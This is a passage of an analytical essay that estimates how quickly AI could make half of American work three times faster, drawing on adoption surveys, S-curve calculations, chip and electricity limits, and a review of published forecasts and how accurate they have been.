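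Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a fellow computer scientist, expect AI to follow a similar course. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, divides the path from a new technique to its effects on society into four stages: better methods, useful products, early adoption, and adaptation by organisations and laws. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. A model that passes the bar exam may still be too unreliable for a law firm to use, the firm's lawyers need time to learn the product, and the courts may have to change their rules. Narayanan estimates in his slides that the whole process will take decades.

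Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that AI often speeds up work that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation keeps the slow parts from changing. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. They also argue that instant access to AI for everyone removes only one of the delays in adoption. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day.

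They acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still considered the framework correct unless something like that happens, and argued that no lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, likewise expect people and organisations to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do.

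*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that gradual early effects don't prove that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. A more specific reply is that office work needs little new equipment. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and perhaps put up a new building, whereas an accounting firm already has computers and needs only a subscription. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms had adopted AI mainly through subscriptions and that the typical firm, unlike in earlier waves of technology, had invested little in new capital. However, the low spending may also reflect what they describe as shallow adoption at most firms, and firms that reorganised properly might have to spend more.

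AI can also help install itself. It can write the code that connects it to a firm's records, draft new procedures and answer staff questions. Electric motors could not redesign the factories they were installed in. People still do much of this work, and OpenAI has sent engineers to help customers such as John Deere. New firms could skip the reorganisation by building their work around AI from the start.

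Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that a better model won't settle a liability dispute or change a licensing law. But their estimate of decades relies on cases in which firms had to replace expensive equipment. For office work, a lag of five to ten years seems more likely than a lag of 30.

### How much Americans use AI at work

Estimates of AI use from surveys in 2026 range from 2 to 78 percent, mostly because the surveys count different things. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) counts firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, also weights firms by number of employees. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveys senior executives, and NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) breaks down those results by country. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp)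 describes a Gallup survey of workers. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* also surveys workers, and it is the only one of these sources that measures the share of all work hours spent using AI.

| What the survey counts | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Firms using AI, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
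| Firms whose executives report any use | November 2025 to January 2026 | 78% | NBER |
| Workers using AI in their job | Second quarter of 2026 | 52% | Kemp |
| Workers using AI daily | Second quarter of 2026 | 15% | Kemp |
| Workers using generative AI for work | August 2026 | 40.5% | Harvard University |
| Work hours in which people use generative AI | August 2026 | 5.3% | Harvard University |
| Work hours saved | August 2026 | 2.1% | Harvard University |

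Even similar questions get different answers. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports another study involving Gallup, in which 54 percent of employees said they had not used AI at work. The wording of questions also affects the results. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks whether they use it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so older and newer figures aren't comparable.

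According to the St. Louis Fed, in more than 80 percent of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI. But the share of workers who use AI for a given job task is above half for fewer than 3 percent of tasks, and it never exceeds 70 percent.

AI had changed firms little by the start of 2026, according to a survey by Yotzov and colleagues of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, and the average productivity gain was 0.29 percent. A large effect would have been surprising, since American workers in a related survey used AI for about 1.8 hours a week. Most of the three years came before AI agents could work for long without help, so the result is a better guide to the effects of chatbots than to those of current systems.

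The executives forecast slightly larger productivity gains over the next three years, averaging 1.4 percent across the four countries and 2.3 percent in the United States. By contrast, a narrow yes to the working question would mean output per hour rising by about half. Firms have recently been good at predicting whether they will use AI, but predicting what it will do for them is harder. In late 2025, over 20 percent expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21 percent were, according to TechInformed.

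### Fitting an S-curve

New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, fastest around the halfway point and slowly again near the end. In the simplest version, the odds of use grow at a constant rate. Odds are the share that uses the technology divided by the share that doesn't, so 10 percent means odds of one to nine and 50 percent means odds of one to one. If *r* is the yearly growth rate on a logarithmic scale, then

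> years needed = ln(final odds / starting odds) / r

Raising adoption from 10 to 50 percent multiplies the odds by nine. The natural logarithm of nine is about 2.2, so the rise takes 2.2 divided by the annual growth rate. That is about seven years at a rate of 0.3 and under four years at 0.6.

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives figures from the survey behind Harvard's tracker. The share of work hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 5.3 percent in August. The table shows how much that single quarter matters and includes the median forecast from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose experts expected AI to assist 18 percent of American work hours in 2030.

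| Basis | Yearly growth rate | Share of hours at the end of 2030 | Year the share reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from November 2024 to May 2026 | 0.30 | 21% | 2035 |
| Expert forecast | 0.27 | 18% | 2036 |
| Data from November 2024 to August 2026 | 0.15 | 10% | 2045 |

In May, use was slightly above the experts' forecast of about 6.0 percent. By August it was below the forecast, at 5.3 percent instead of 6.4. If the slower trend continues, the share in 2030 will be close to the 10 percent that the general public predicted when the panel's organisers asked them the same question.

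The fall may be temporary. Summer holidays, especially among teachers, and a slightly different sample could each explain part of it. But the share of workers using AI also dropped, from 45 percent in May to 40.5 percent, roughly its November 2025 level (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Until a few more quarters of data arrive, a range of 0.15 to 0.3 is safer than either figure.

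AI became far more capable between November 2024 and August 2026, but the share of hours in which people used it rose by only about a quarter. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption doesn't simply follow capability.

The formula also assumes that use eventually reaches every hour of work. If use levelled off at 60 percent, going from 10 to 50 percent would take 3.2 divided by the growth rate, or nearly 11 years at a rate of 0.3. Early data can't show where use will level off.

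### Light use and use that cuts time to a third

So far, most of this use is light. In August, out of every 100 hours worked, people used AI during 5.3 hours and reported that it saved them 2.1. The work done in those 5.3 hours would have taken 7.4 hours without AI, so AI sped it up by a factor of about 1.4, less than half of what the working question requires.

These figures also put an upper limit on the share of work that already goes at least three times as fast. Such work saves at least 40 minutes of every hour it used to take. Even if all the reported savings came from such work, it would make up only about 3 percent of all work. The true share is probably lower, perhaps 1 percent, because most people save a little time on many tasks. But a survey of workers can miss tasks that firms have handed over to AI completely.

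This deeper kind of use would have to grow at a rate of about 0.33 to get from 3 percent to half of all work by the end of 2036, or 0.44 if it starts from 1 percent. Both rates are higher than the growth rate of assisted hours so far, so a forecaster who expects it to reach half by then must also expect adoption to speed up.

Adoption could speed up, because a tool that does a whole job gives firms a much stronger reason to reorganise than one that drafts emails. Some firms already use AI much more than others. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top tenth of the company's business customers by usage generate 8.3 times as much AI output per user as typical firms. That figure measures the volume of text and code, not the time saved.

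With an S-curve and a guess about the speed of adoption, we can calculate the latest date by which AI would have to cross the capability threshold for a rapid transition. Suppose that on the day AI crosses it, 5 percent of work already takes a third of the time it used to.

| Yearly growth rate | Years from 5 to 50 percent | Latest date to cross the capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | Early 2027 |
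| 0.6 | 5 | Early 2032 |
| 1.0 | 3 | Early 2034 |

If firms adopted AI for each kind of work as soon as it could do that work, they would start from more than 5 percent, and the lag would be shorter.

Hours saved are a better measure of progress towards AI speeding up most work than the share of working hours that are AI-assisted, which can mislead in both directions. If AI tripled the speed of half of all work and people took on nothing new, AI-assisted work would fill only a quarter of the remaining hours. People could also use AI in every hour they worked and still save very little time.

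### Hands-on work and robots

Anthropic estimates that hands-on tasks take up at least a third of American working hours, and the Anthropic Institute's scenarios place 38 percent of workers outside the cognitive occupations. If none of those workers' jobs got much faster, about four-fifths of the work in cognitive jobs would have to take a third of the time for the answer to be yes. Adoption starting at 3 percent would then need a growth rate of 0.42 instead of 0.33.

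AI use in hands-on jobs is generally low. About 10.4 percent of licensed practical nurses and 5.3 percent of animal caretakers use it, and the St. Louis Fed found no reported use for driving trucks or collecting specimens from patients. Nearly half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers do use AI, but probably for planning and messages, which helps them without making the washing and pressing any faster.

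Few robots can yet compete with people on cost, but driving is one of their most promising uses. The expert panel's median forecast was for self-driving cars to grow from 0.27 percent of American rideshare trips in late 2024 to 20 percent by the end of 2030, while the public expected 12 percent. Narayanan points out that self-driving took decades to develop, partly because the cars had to learn by driving. Language models could learn from existing text, but nobody has a comparable record of how to lift a patient or feed a cable through an old wall.

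Manufacturers would also have to build robots in large numbers. Suppose AI tripled the speed of office work that makes up 40 percent of all hours, and hands-on work had to supply another 10 percent to reach half. About 160 million Americans work, so that 10 percent equals the work of 16 million people. To triple its speed, robots would have to do two-thirds of it. If each robot worked two shifts and replaced two people, the country would need more than five million robots. At a million a year, delivering them would take over five years, so capable and affordable robots would have to be on sale by about 2031.

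### Chips, electricity and data centres

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that all the world's AI computing in spring 2026 could do the work of only about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities. To barely qualify as a rapid transition, AI would have to take over about a third of all American work hours, the labour of some 53 million people. That would use more than half of the world's capacity for the United States alone, not counting the chips AI companies want for research.

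The stock of chips has been growing more than threefold a year, however, and even much slower growth would multiply it many times over by 2036. Cost is also unlikely to be the obstacle. Todd estimates that an H100, a widely used AI chip, rents for about $2 an hour and can run about ten GPT-5-level workers. A shortage might push the rent to $50 an hour, the pay of a typical American office worker, but each AI worker would still cost only $5 an hour.

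GPT-5 isn't good enough to triple the speed of half of all work, and a system that is good enough might need far more computing per task. The cost of computing normally falls by about 30 percent a year, but it had already risen by 30 percent in the four months before Todd wrote.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the electricity needed. At ten AI workers per chip, 53 million AI workers would need about 5.3 million chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, they would use about 1.5 percent of American electricity. Systems that needed ten times as much computing would use about 15 percent, unless chips became more efficient. The expert panel's median forecast was that AI would use 7 percent of American electricity in 2030 and 12 percent in 2040. Supplying several percent more electricity is feasible within a decade, but it requires new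 power stations and transmission lines, which are slow to build.

Local opposition slows data centre construction and has already led developers to cancel projects. Residents near a planned data centre may object to its noise, water use or effect on their electricity bills, and may get little from it in return. Developers can often build elsewhere, because the AI a bookkeeper uses doesn't need to run nearby, so a cancelled project usually means delay and higher costs. A statewide or national ban would matter more. Cunningham and colleagues also note that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow the use of AI even after the technical obstacles have gone.

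Limits on chips and power seem a less serious obstacle to adopting AI in office work than the need to reorganise that work. They would matter more if adoption were fast, because demand would then come within a few years instead of being spread over a decade.

### Models that developers hold back

Firms can only adopt models that they can buy or download, and developers don't release every model they use. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models. A developer may hold back its strongest model because the model could help criminals attack computer systems, because the developer can't yet control it reliably, or because the developer's chips are more useful for its own research than for serving customers.

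AI could therefore cross the capability threshold inside a company before anyone else knew. Deployment might then be delayed for as long as the developer held the model back, since other firms can't reorganise around a system they haven't tested. The delay would be shorter if a rival released an equally good system, or if the developer sold a restricted version, since work such as bookkeeping doesn't require the ability to break into computer networks. The held-back model could also shorten the delay by helping to build a cheaper, safer successor for public release.

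## Reading other people's probabilities

Almost nobody has published a probability for the working question or anything very close to it. Most forecasters predict what AI will be able to do, how fast AI research will go, or how fast the economy will grow, so the table lists each forecast with the event it predicts and any condition it assumes.

| Who | When asked | Event | Answer | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
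| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts | Summer 2025 | Share of panellists who will call AI progress by 2030 "rapid" | 23% | Capability |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | From October 2025 | "Rapid" is a future panel's most common choice for 2030 | 14% | Capability |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100, about 20% by 2039 | Capability, office work only |
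| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows down | 35–65% | Capability, office work only |
| METR's pilot, experts and superforecasters | 2025 | AI progress runs three times as fast for two years before 2029 | 20% and 8% | Pace of AI progress |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters | 2022 | World economy grows more than 15% in one year before 2100 | 25% and 2.5% | Output |
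| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts | June–July 2026 | Advanced economies grow at least 10% in 2050, if AI progress by 2030 is rapid | 10% | Output |
| Benjamin Moll, judging by the stakes of the bet | 2026 | American GDP per person rises 15% within a year by the end of 2033 | Below 20% | Output |

None of these forecasts covers the deployment threshold, which determines the answer to the working question. The closest is the expert panel's forecast of AI-assisted work hours, but that doesn't measure how much time AI saves.

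### The expert panel

The first number in the table is the most quoted and the least useful. Because of the flawed survey question, it is an expected share of panellists, but people still repeat it as a probability. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the corrected wording, while Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* presents the number as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

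The spring 2026 answers about AGI are easier to use. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.25 gives about 20 percent by 2039, and slightly less by the end of 2036, though multiplying two medians is only a rough guide to what any one expert believes. Superforecasters gave the same 80 percent and a median year of 2047. The panel also forecast when the rapid scenario would arrive, but the Forecasting Research Institute's published highlights include dates only for AGI.

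AGI, as the panel defines it, has to beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The capability threshold is easier to reach in one important way, since it only requires that people using AI could do half of all work three times as fast. An expert who gives AGI a 15 to 20 percent chance of arriving by 2036 should therefore give the threshold a higher chance by then.

Most panellists haven't changed their minds much. The institute asked them twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the spring, experts gave a 35 percent chance to an impact like electricity's and another 35 percent to a bigger one.

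They underestimated the pace of progress on at least one measure of capability. In April 2026 the best AI could complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave an even chance of eight hours by 2030. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The length of task that models can complete has recently doubled every 3.6 months. If the length at 80 percent reliability grew at that rate, it would go from 3.1 hours to eight in about five months. The superforecasters' date for eight hours was 2028, which still looks late.

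The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters now give similar answers to most questions about AI research. Where they differ, the experts tend to predict more progress. Their written reasons differ more than their forecasts do. Some think spending on data centres is a bubble, and others expect AI agents to let companies multiply their revenue without hiring.

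### Growth forecasts for a world with rapid progress

Karger and colleagues asked five groups for growth forecasts: economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Each person gave one forecast with no conditions and one for each of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. With no conditions, the median forecast in every group was 2.5 percent a year, compared with the 2.0 percent that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect over the medium run. Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61 percent chance. If progress was rapid, they expected annual growth to be 3.5 percent by 2050 and the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent.

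The 14 percent chance that the economists give the rapid scenario has little effect on their growth forecast. If growth is 3.5 percent in that scenario and 2.5 percent overall, growth in the other scenarios must average about 2.3 percent. An economist who raised the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent and changed nothing else would forecast growth of 2.9 percent.

Karger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion more formally. They split the variation in people's long-run forecasts into two sources: different beliefs about AI progress, and different beliefs about how a given amount of progress would affect the economy. Beliefs about economic effects explained more of the variation. Forecasts also varied much more within each group of people than between groups.

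The expert panel was somewhat more optimistic about the same scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 was rapid, and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10 percent.

All of these conditional growth forecasts are for 2050 or the years just before it, so they are weak evidence about whether the output threshold will be met by a single year of very fast growth before 2037. Someone who expected a short burst of growth like the one in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario could still forecast 3.5 percent for 2050.

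An average of 3.5 percent would look too low for the whole period from 2030 to 2050. Regulation and habit could delay the use of the scenario's AI and robots, and Karger and colleagues told respondents to allow for that. But firms seem unlikely to go two decades without using machines that are as cheap and reliable as people.

### The pilot survey on faster AI progress

METR's pilot had only eight experts and ten superforecasters, so one or two people could shift a median noticeably. Two years of progress at an average of three times the old pace would have to begin by January 2027 to finish before 2029. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled makes this more likely than it looked in 2025, but the two-year average would still have to be well above the pace in October.

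The pilot's most useful result came from asking both groups to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability rose to 18 percent, while the experts' hardly moved, at 20.5 percent. So the two groups nearly agreed about AI progress when they assumed the same AI capabilities.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year. The experts' median probability for each event was above 18 percent, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Telling both groups to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. As in the study of economists, most of the disagreement was about how very capable AI would affect the world.

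### How the AI Futures Project extrapolates coding uplift

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its forecasters used to extrapolate METR's time horizons, but couldn't agree on how long a horizon an automated coder would need. In August 2026 they switched to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

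An uplift of one means AI makes no difference, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that uplift minus one, the part due to AI, grows exponentially:

> months until the automated coder = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the target at 20. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. The other rows change one of these inputs at a time.

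| Inputs | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | May 2028 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Target uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

The last two values of present uplift come from METR's second developer trial, whose results METR thinks are too low. Even a starting value of 1.04 delays the date by only about two years. So the forecast depends less on how useful AI is now than on whether its usefulness keeps growing exponentially for several years.

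The doubling time is harder to defend. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The forecasters acknowledge that staff probably overstate the gain, but argue that this wouldn't affect the growth rate unless the exaggeration had been increasing. That is right if staff exaggerate the part above one by a constant factor. But if they report twice the true uplift, the true values were about 0.6 and 2. Uplift minus one would then start below zero, and the formula couldn't give a doubling time.

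### How those forecasts moved during 2026

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates for the automated coder earlier by well over a year, and moved them again in August. Two of the three researchers gave the automated coder an even chance of arriving by these dates, using all their evidence and assuming that AI companies went as fast as they technically could.

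| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Most of the April change came from newer and longer time horizons, but part of it came from Kokotajlo's judgement. He had thought an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80 percent of the time, and he cut that to one-year tasks after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. The ranges were still wide in August, when Lifland's 80 percent range for the arrival of the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

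METR's report on Anthropic then led to a much larger revision. In August, Kokotajlo had given an even chance that the superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than the automated coder, would arrive before 2029. By November, everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

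Lifland and colleagues checked the new date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending the speed-ups reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028, and extending the share of research tasks that Claude handles at each level of autonomy gives late 2027. These methods rely on much of the same evidence, most of it from one company, so their agreement supports the date less than agreement between independent methods would.

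The earliest date, February 2027, came from the group's full simulation. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, which was their reading of METR's report. But in August, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of that much acceleration below 4 percent. When a model gives such a low probability to something that then happens, its structure may be wrong, and the few simulations that match may be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. METR's evidence is also compatible with a speedup of only 1.3-fold, which would make the case for 2027 much weaker.

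Other people who follow AI closely have moved in the same direction, though not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a somewhat under 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also thinks many of the November revisions were overdue, because AI companies had already been reporting rapid internal progress. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60 percent chance of AI research that needs no people by the end of 2028.

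The AI Futures dates leave out a deliberate slowdown, so someone who wants an overall forecast has to add it. Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* reports that a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, gave a 19 percent chance that governments or companies would choose to delay top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) by a year or more. Including the panel's forecasts makes AI Futures' median dates seven to nine months later. This assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly. A slowdown seems more likely if progress is alarmingly fast, which would mostly delay the earliest dates.

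AI that beat top experts at virtually all cognitive work would probably cross the capability threshold, or come very close, even without robots. Whether it arrived in 2027 or 2030 matters less for the working question than for AI safety, because even a 2030 arrival would leave firms more than six years to put it to use. If it arrived in 2035, the answer to the working question would very probably be no.

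### What Cunningham's growth forecasts have in common

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts of how much AI would add to annual growth. Acemoglu's is the lowest, at 0.07 percentage points. Most of the others, from organisations such as the OECD, the IMF and Goldman Sachs, are below three percentage points. Only two are in double digits. A model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh gives growth of about 18 percent a year, and Epoch AI's GATE model gives 30 percent.

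The low forecasts are less independent than they appear. The IMF's forecast for Europe uses Acemoglu's method with almost the same three inputs. The European Central Bank also uses his method, and Penn Wharton shares his assumption that firms can profitably automate 23 percent of exposed tasks. The Bank for International Settlements took its estimate of the productivity gain from two earlier forecasts, one of them by Goldman Sachs, then worked out the consequences for the rest of the economy. Averaging all 14 forecasts would count a few old assumptions many times.

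The high forecasts depend on their own assumptions. Korinek and Suh get 18 percent growth by assuming that machines can do every task within 20 years, and even faster growth if that takes only five. Neither result is an estimate of how likely full automation is. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, doesn't expect American growth to average 30 percent a year over the next ten years, and thinks growth that fast will come later. Many public statements by technologists are also hard to read as forecasts. Moll and Imas note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year, but "could" is compatible with almost any probability.

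Published models from the two camps differ more than the forecasts of people who work in the two fields. Karger and colleagues found that AI company employees had the same median growth forecast as economists, 2.5 percent a year. People who write essays about 30 percent growth may be unusual even within AI companies.

### Why debate has not brought the camps together

Superforecasters and AI experts still disagree about the chance of extreme growth, and structured debate hasn't reduced the disagreement. At the start of the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 5 percent chance that world economic growth would exceed 15 percent in at least one year before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 25 percent. After months of exchanging arguments, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent and the experts' was still 25 percent.

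Asterisk concludes that the arguments on both sides are too weak, and we can use Bayes' rule to work out how strong one would have to be. Under the rule, people should multiply the odds they give an event by how many times as likely the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. Suppose both groups see evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming. The superforecasters' 2.5 percent becomes about 5 percent and the experts' 25 percent becomes 40 percent. Both groups have reacted correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 22.5 to 35 percentage points. To bring the superforecasters up to 25 percent, the evidence would have to be 13 times as likely if explosive growth is coming than if it isn't.

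Economic models rarely provide evidence that strong. Evidence about AI capabilities doesn't settle the question either, since Moll and Imas agree with technologists about capabilities but still doubt double-digit growth.

Cunningham's view, as Karger and colleagues describe it, is that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues' survey evidence suggests that the main disagreement, at least among the people they surveyed, is about the effects AI would have at a given level of capability. But part of that disagreement may really be about capabilities, because two people can accept the same written scenario and still imagine different machines. For instance, they may differ on how well the robots could work in an old house with badly documented wiring.

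Data from the firms that reorganize most around AI would be more persuasive than further debate. If those firms needed a third of the usual staff hours for the same finished work, the case for rapid deployment would be much stronger. If even they kept finding work that AI couldn't speed up, technologists should lower their forecasts.

### Track records

Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated the inputs to AI progress. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates. Superforecasters expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 a year from 2024 to 2030, and experts expected 1.4 to 1.7. Epoch's range was 1.6 to 4.5, and the yearly tripling that Cunningham and colleagues used falls well inside it. Superforecasters also expected the most expensive training run in 2024 to cost $35 million, when Epoch's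 estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. The experts were closer on both growth and spending, but their growth forecasts were still too low.

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction at first. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65 percent as fast as their scenario described, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would reach 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the actual best was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. People can be generous when they grade their own predictions, especially the qualitative ones, but most of these numbers are public.

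By November 2026, the group calculated that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. This result doesn't offset the earlier miss, because it relies on METR's rough estimate of a single quantity.

Epoch AI reviewed a larger set of forecasts, from a survey that asked 421 people what would happen by the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so as a group they expected much faster AI progress than most of the public.

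| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
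| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though some were too high and others too low. The revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the survey used an out-of-date starting figure, but tripling the correct figure would still have given only about $19 billion. The forecast of public concern was about three times too high.

People in the survey who expected full automation by 2030 were no more accurate about the next year's benchmark scores than those who expected it later. A good record on those scores is therefore little help in choosing between a forecast of full automation by 2030 and one of 2045. Even people who agree about the scores can disagree about what they mean for ordinary work.

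Longer forecasts show a similar split between technical and social questions. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) predicted chatbots, models that reason by writing notes to themselves, and AI agents. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that most of its technical predictions held up but most of its political and cultural ones didn't. Nardo thinks AI forecasters did well by extending straight lines on graphs, and that this method often fails for politics and the economy. *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* credits Cotra, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Peter Wildeford with predictions closer to the truth than the consensus was, and says their remaining errors were mostly underestimates. Choosing forecasters after they have succeeded makes their whole group look more accurate than it was, though Cotra did come third and Wildeford fourteenth out of 421 in Epoch's survey.

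### How much weight each group has earned

People who extrapolate measured trends deserve the most weight on AI capabilities over the next year or two. Superforecasters and the wider expert panel have tended to predict progress that was too slow, though in spring 2026 the superforecasters were ahead of the experts on time horizons. Economists have less of a track record here. They gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance before most of 2026's progress, so that figure is probably too low now. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 is worth taking seriously, but its median for the automated coder moved by two years in the eight months to August. Even sympathetic readers such as Mowshowitz expect the superhuman researcher somewhat later than the project does.

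Forecasts of AI adoption have been both too low and too high. AI companies' revenue in 2025 was almost twice what even enthusiasts expected, but by August 2026 Americans' use of AI at work had fallen behind the expert panel's forecast. Both can happen if a small number of firms and programmers buy a great deal of AI while most workers use a little. Nobody has yet shown skill at predicting how fast AI will cut the human time that ordinary work takes.

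Nobody has a real track record in forecasting AI-driven growth either, because the forecasts in Cunningham's collection mostly cover a decade or more and the oldest dates from 2023. Economists know much more than AI researchers about how technology has affected output in the past, which is a good reason to trust them on what happens when AI speeds up some tasks but not others. Their knowledge is a weaker reason to trust them about machines that can do nearly everything, because no economy has ever had such machines.

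Prediction platforms and AI forecasters don't yet fill the gap. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that platforms cover only a small selection of popular questions and that disputes over wording can decide the outcome. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, so anyone can cheaply get a good forecast of next year's benchmark scores or AI revenue. No one has tested whether they are as good at conditional forecasts, such as how fast the economy would grow if AI progress were rapid. Such forecasts are also hard to score, because if the rapid scenario doesn't come true by 2030, nobody will find out whether the economists' forecast of 3.5 percent was right.

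## Building an estimate of your own

Published forecasts don't answer the working question directly, so a forecaster has to combine a guess about capability with a guess about adoption. Seven probabilities are enough, and the first four are the chances that AI crosses the capability threshold by the end of 2029, between 2030 and 2033, between 2034 and 2036, or later if ever. The other three are the chances that deployment follows by the end of 2036 if AI crosses the threshold in the first, second or third of those periods.

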